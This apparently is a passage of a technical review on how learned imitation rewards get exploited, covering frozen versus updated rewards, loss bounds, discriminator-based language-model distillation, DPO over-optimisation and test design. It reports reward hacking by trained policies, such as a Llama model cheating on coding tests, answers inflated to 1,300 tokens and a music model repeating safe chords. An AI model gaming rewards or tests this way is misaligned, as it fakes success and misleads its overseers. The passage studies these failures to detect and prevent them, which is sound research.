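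Scherer and colleagues used the CSIL++ method to refine pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on six simulated tasks. On a threading task, it raised the success rate from 14% to 92%, so the policy learned to finish that task despite any bias in its reward. But the result depends on a success signal from the simulator, which ends the episode when the task is complete. This gives the learner information that the demonstrations alone might not. A negative reward, such as the baselines' −1, is safe in this set-up because only success triggers an absorbing state. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the arm could learn from the same reward to drop it immediately.

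## Frozen and updated rewards under long optimisation

The longer a policy trains against a frozen reward, the more chances it has to find behaviour that the reward scores too highly. The resulting loss in true performance stays small however long training lasts if the reward is nearly right everywhere, but it can be total if the reward is right only on the demonstrations. Updating the reward gives a different kind of guarantee, which depends on how well the updates work.

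### How much a frozen reward can cost

Let r* be an ideal imitation reward, one that the expert maximises, and let r̂ be a frozen reward that never differs from it by more than ε. The discount weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the two rewards give any policy totals that differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). A policy that maximises r̂ does at least as well as the expert under r̂. Switching to r* can raise the expert's total by ε/(1 − γ) at most and lower the policy's by the same amount, so

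loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

If the ideal reward is 1 per step for perfect imitation, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the policy can lose at most 10 of a possible discounted return of 100. The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose r̂ gives the expert's behaviour 0.95 instead of 1, and a clumsier behaviour 0.96 instead of 0.91. The policy then chooses the clumsier behaviour and loses 9.

This limit does not hold if the reward is accurate only on the demonstrations. Suppose r̂ gives 0.95 to every demonstrated step and 0.97 to an undemonstrated behaviour whose ideal reward is 0. A policy that can repeat that behaviour forever loses the full 100, even though r̂ was never off by more than 0.05 on the expert's data. In the earlier RED example, if the prediction error for running had been 0.0005 instead of 0.002, running would have earned more than walking, and more training would have made the policy worse.

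The same argument gives a more precise limit:

loss ≤ (u + o)/(1 − γ)

Here u is the average amount by which r̂ underrates the expert's behaviour, and o is the average amount by which it overrates the trained policy's. The demonstrations can be used to check u but not o, because o depends on behaviour the policy hasn't produced yet.

Keeping the policy close to the expert also limits o. If the policy visits no state-action pair more than three times as often as the expert, o is at most three times the reward's average error on the expert's behaviour. With an average error of 0.01, the loss is at most 4. This bound is one reason to penalise a policy for moving away from a cloned starting point, though such penalties rarely set a strict limit on how often the policy visits each pair.

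Both limits compare total reward under r*, so any fault in r* carries over to them. If r* depends only on whether the expert ever did something, a policy can loiter on demonstrated behaviour without losing reward under r*, and a small ε doesn't prevent this.

### What updating the reward can guarantee

Swamy and colleagues derive a guarantee that doesn't require any single reward to be accurate. They treat imitation as a game over episodes of T steps. One player picks a reward r from a fixed class to make the expert look as much better than the policy as possible:

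gap(π, r) = (1/T) × (the expert's expected total of r − the policy's expected total of r)

The other player picks the policy to make this gap small. If the gap is at most ε for every reward in the class, the policy's total reward is within Tε of the expert's under each of them, including the unknown true reward. Swamy and colleagues halve the rewards in the game, so they state the bound as 2Tε. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, the policy's total is at most 20 below the expert's, where totals can range from −1,000 to 1,000.

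Once the policy has learned to exploit a reward, that reward is no longer the worst one for the policy, so the first player in this game switches to a reward that exposes the exploit. Freezing the reward tests the policy against only one member of the class.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the class of rewards contains the true one. Suppose the class contains only rewards that rise or fall in proportion to speed, and the expert robot always walks at 1.3 metres per second. A policy that stands still half the time and runs at 2.6 metres per second the other half has the same average speed, so every reward in the class gives it the same average score as the expert. If the true reward subtracts the squared departure from 1.3, this policy loses 1.69 on every step. A richer class would distinguish the two, but it also needs more demonstrations, because a very flexible reward can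 separate a handful of recordings from any new behaviour, however good.

The policy must also be able to copy the expert, so that a gap of zero is possible, and the learner must be able to evaluate the rewards. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that a learner can't solve the game directly when the rewards depend on information it never sees, such as the traffic light in the junction example.

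Finally, training has to get close to the solution of the game. Swamy and colleagues prove that this takes a manageable number of rounds in a version where the reward changes gradually and the policy finds its best response each time. Finding that response can be very hard. A task with two choices at each of 20 steps, where every choice leads somewhere new, has more than a million possible paths. Practical methods take a few gradient steps instead of finding the best response, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

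The policy's best response also needs an entropy bonus. Swamy and colleagues note that without one, the policy typically jumps about as the reward changes, like the robot that swung between running and standing still. However, Luo and colleagues proved that the bonus keeps GAIL from settling exactly at the expert's policy.

Methods that compare actions only in the states the expert visited, such as behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, have a much weaker guarantee, because one mistake can spoil the rest of an episode. Their upper bound on loss is 2εT². In the example above that is 20,000, ten times the largest possible loss.

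### Freezing a language model's discriminator

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to reproduce the answers of a larger one, the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

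One experiment compares this method, called GAD, with a version that freezes the discriminator. In the frozen version, the student first trained on the teacher's answers for one epoch (one pass through the data). The researchers then paused the student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. In GAD, the student and discriminator trained together for one epoch and then against each other for two more.

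With the frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps. Its answers grew as long as 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and no longer resembled the teacher's. Chi and colleagues saw no such exploitation in GAD over thousands of steps. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen discriminator, described earlier, also rewarded this drift.

Length may play the same role here as speed did for the robot. If the teacher's answers were usually longer than the starting student's, a discriminator could tell them apart by favouring longer answers, and nothing in its training data would show that an answer can be too long.

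The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two discriminators were trained differently before the student began to optimise against them, and the frozen one had been trained on outputs from only one version of the student. Freezing GAD's own discriminator at several points would have isolated the effect better. For the main results, Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the best score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, which could hide a milder form of the same exploit in GAD.

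Mu and colleagues' test on simulated characters showed that a frozen discriminator can fail as a reward while a frozen model of the expert's behaviour alone still works. GAD's result is therefore evidence against freezing a discriminator, but it doesn't show that every frozen reward will fail.

### When updates erase earlier corrections

Updating a discriminator only on the latest policy can undo what it learned from earlier policies. Suppose a policy used to invent facts in 20% of its answers and now does so in 0.1%. A batch of 256 new answers then has a 77% chance of containing no invented facts. After enough such batches, the discriminator may drift until it rates invented facts highly again, and the policy can go back to inventing them.

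*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for GAD. Half of each discriminator batch came from older comparisons between the teacher and the student, while the student still learned only from its new answers. Total discriminator training stayed the same.

The older data also make the reward less sensitive to temporary changes. The ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B, where the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time. A reward trained on the current student alone scores A 2.77 higher than B. If half the batch comes from earlier students that gave A half the time, the difference falls to 2.01.

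The discriminator's accuracy on new answers dropped below chance six times in a single training run with GAD and once in a single run with the older data. When its accuracy is below chance, the discriminator rates the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, so the reward is misleading. The student also differed between the two runs, so the difference in accuracy doesn't come from the discriminator alone.

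Answer quality also improved. Three language models scored the answers on a scale where 50 means equal to a reference answer. Averaged over four test sets, the older data raised GAD's score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. GAD had scored 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than plain training on the teacher's answers, so the discriminator's training data mattered about as much as having a discriminator.

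The store held 4,096 older comparisons, enough for about 16 of the run's 748 adversarial steps. It could prevent sudden swings, but not the return of an exploit that the student had abandoned 100 steps earlier.

### Exploits that survive an updated discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* trained a model to play chords under a live melody. Frozen networks rewarded chords that fitted the melody, and the policy exploited them by repeating a few safe chords. The researchers added an updated discriminator that judged whether the chords resembled real music, along with hand-written penalties for faults such as silence and repetition. The table shows the effects of changing these parts. Harmony is the share of the melody that belongs to the chord being played, and diversity estimates how many distinct patterns the model produces.

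| Version | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Full method | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Double weight on the discriminator | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| No hand-written penalties | Invalid output | Invalid output |
| Only the penalty for invalid output | 0.488 | 25.1 |
| Real music | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity. But without the hand-written penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the discriminator was still being updated.

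The update schedule may help explain this. After a warm-up, the discriminator trained only when its average reward for the policy's recent output exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to D of about 0.63. This kept training stable but left the discriminator unchanged for long stretches, with 67 updates in the whole run compared with 1,000 for the policy. An exploit that earned most of its reward from the frozen networks could stay below the threshold and never trigger a correction.

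*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar problem with mathematics and science questions. In some runs of its method, R-AIRL, the learned reward rose while accuracy on unseen questions did not, even with the stabilisers described earlier. This was more common when the discriminator scored every token than when it scored only the end of an answer.

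The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems. After ordinary training on the demonstrations, the model solved 70.1% of the problems. With R-AIRL, it solved 85.8% when each answer got one score, but only 38.4% when every token got a score. The study attributes the poor result to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. It's hard to say how much of the drop was due to exploitation and how much to unstable training.

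The same token-level reward was still useful for choosing between answers. Sampling 16 answers from the poorly trained policy and keeping the one with the highest reward raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. Choosing the best of 16 optimises against the reward far less than hundreds of training steps do, so a reward that works for choosing answers may not work for training.

The choice of training examples mattered more than some of the stabilisers. With a smaller model, labelling all of the policy's answers as bad gave 31% accuracy. Labelling an answer as good if its final result agreed with the expert's raised accuracy to 56%. Frequent updates are of limited use if the discriminator can tell the policy's answers from the expert's by their style. Clipping extreme rewards made little difference, with accuracy between 52% and 58% at every setting, including no clipping.

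A scorer can also be trained against deliberate exploits before it is frozen. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one language model to exploit a frozen reward and a second network to detect the exploits. They then froze the detector and trained a new policy, reducing the rewards that the detector flagged as suspicious. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new policy's rate of cheating on coding tests was 18.4%, compared with 56.9% under the unprotected reward and 3.8% before reinforcement learning. The original reward came from human preferences, but the approach could also apply to imitation because it gives a frozen scorer examples of behaviour that the demonstrations lack.

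### Implicit rewards in language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. The trained model π implies a reward for each answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where π₀ is the model before training and β sets the scale. DPO raises the implied reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

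Using an implicit reward doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, as models moved further from their starting point. The models had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, because the researchers lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

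To see how an implicit reward can go wrong, suppose the training data contain a preferred answer and a rejected one but omit a third possible answer.

| Answer | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Not in the data | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO's loss is the same. But in the second outcome, the model usually gives an answer that nobody has judged.

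Imitation from demonstrations avoids this problem. Cloning maximises the probability of the expert's answer, so it would favour the first outcome. Methods based on IQ-Learn keep that term in their objective, but their offline versions still leave the values unconstrained after token sequences the expert never wrote. So the DPO results show that an implicit reward can be over-optimised, but not how quickly this would happen with IQ-Learn.

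*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that its extracted rewards correlate with measures of task performance, and suggests that demonstrations could therefore yield more accurate and robust rewards. As with IQ-Learn on control tasks, this correlation doesn't rule out exploits.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained new policies on a recovered reward. They started with a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then trained a separate network to distinguish its answers from those it gave before RLHF. The recovered reward correlated with the original at 0.89 or higher. In direct comparisons with the model they were imitating, policies trained on the recovered reward won between 48% and 52% of the time.

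The recovered reward also contained the original reward's faults. Beigi and colleagues broke it down into features and identified those linked to exploits, such as needless length, with over 90% precision. If the expert has learned to exploit its own reward, an accurate imitation reward will give high scores to the same exploits. By the definition used here, a policy that copies those exploits is not exploiting the imitation reward, though it still does the task badly.

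### What a fair test needs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed how to measure over-optimisation. They used a fixed reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human judges and trained a second model on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score. The two scores eventually diverged, and the shape of the gold-score curve depended on whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of several samples. In simulated control tasks, the environment's true reward is already available and can serve as the gold standard.

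A test of frozen and updated imitation rewards could follow the same approach:

1. Use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, starting policy, demonstrations and amount of training for every reward.
2. Compare a scorer that updates throughout with copies of it frozen at several points.
3. Continue training well after the learned reward has levelled off.
4. Record the learned reward and the true performance at regular intervals, and report the final policy as well as the best one.

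The final return alone can't reveal an exploit. The table shows two made-up training runs that end with the same return.

| | One third through | Two thirds through | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, learned reward | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Run 1, true return | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Run 2, learned reward | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Run 2, true return | 75 | 95 | 70 |

The first policy is still learning and needs more training. The second has begun to exploit the reward, and more training would probably make it worse. Reporting only the best return would hide this problem, since the second run would then score 95. In R-AIRL, for example, the final scores come from the checkpoint that answered the most validation questions correctly, so they can understate a late decline.

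Updated rewards need extra care because their values aren't comparable over time. SQIL's effective reward, for example, falls as a policy gets better at imitating the expert. If a discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, the policy may match the expert, or the discriminator may have stopped working. Scoring recordings from every stage of training with one saved copy of the reward makes the values comparable, but only the true performance shows whether a higher score reflects better behaviour.

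Episode length can also distort the results. Chirra and colleagues fixed every episode at 1,000 steps in their simulated-body tasks, so a policy couldn't gain reward by surviving longer. They also trained with 16 random seeds, far more than the three or five in many of the studies above. They didn't fix the length in their arcade-style games because doing so made performance much worse. A full test should include both fixed-length and variable-length episodes, since fixed lengths hide any survival or termination bias that would matter in use.

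A reward can also pass the test because the policy was too weak to find its errors. A good result would be more convincing if researchers started the policy from unusual states, trained it for longer, or deliberately searched for exploits, as Beigi and colleagues did.

The original studies of SQIL, IQ-Learn, PWIL and RED don't compare the four methods in this way. Garg and colleagues come closest, comparing IQ-Learn with SQIL mainly on returns and reward correlations. The published scores can't be combined to rank all four rewards because the studies' experts, numbers of demonstrations and learning algorithms differed too much. Chirra and colleagues describe the evidence for IQ-Learn and ValueDICE as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better across several benchmarks.
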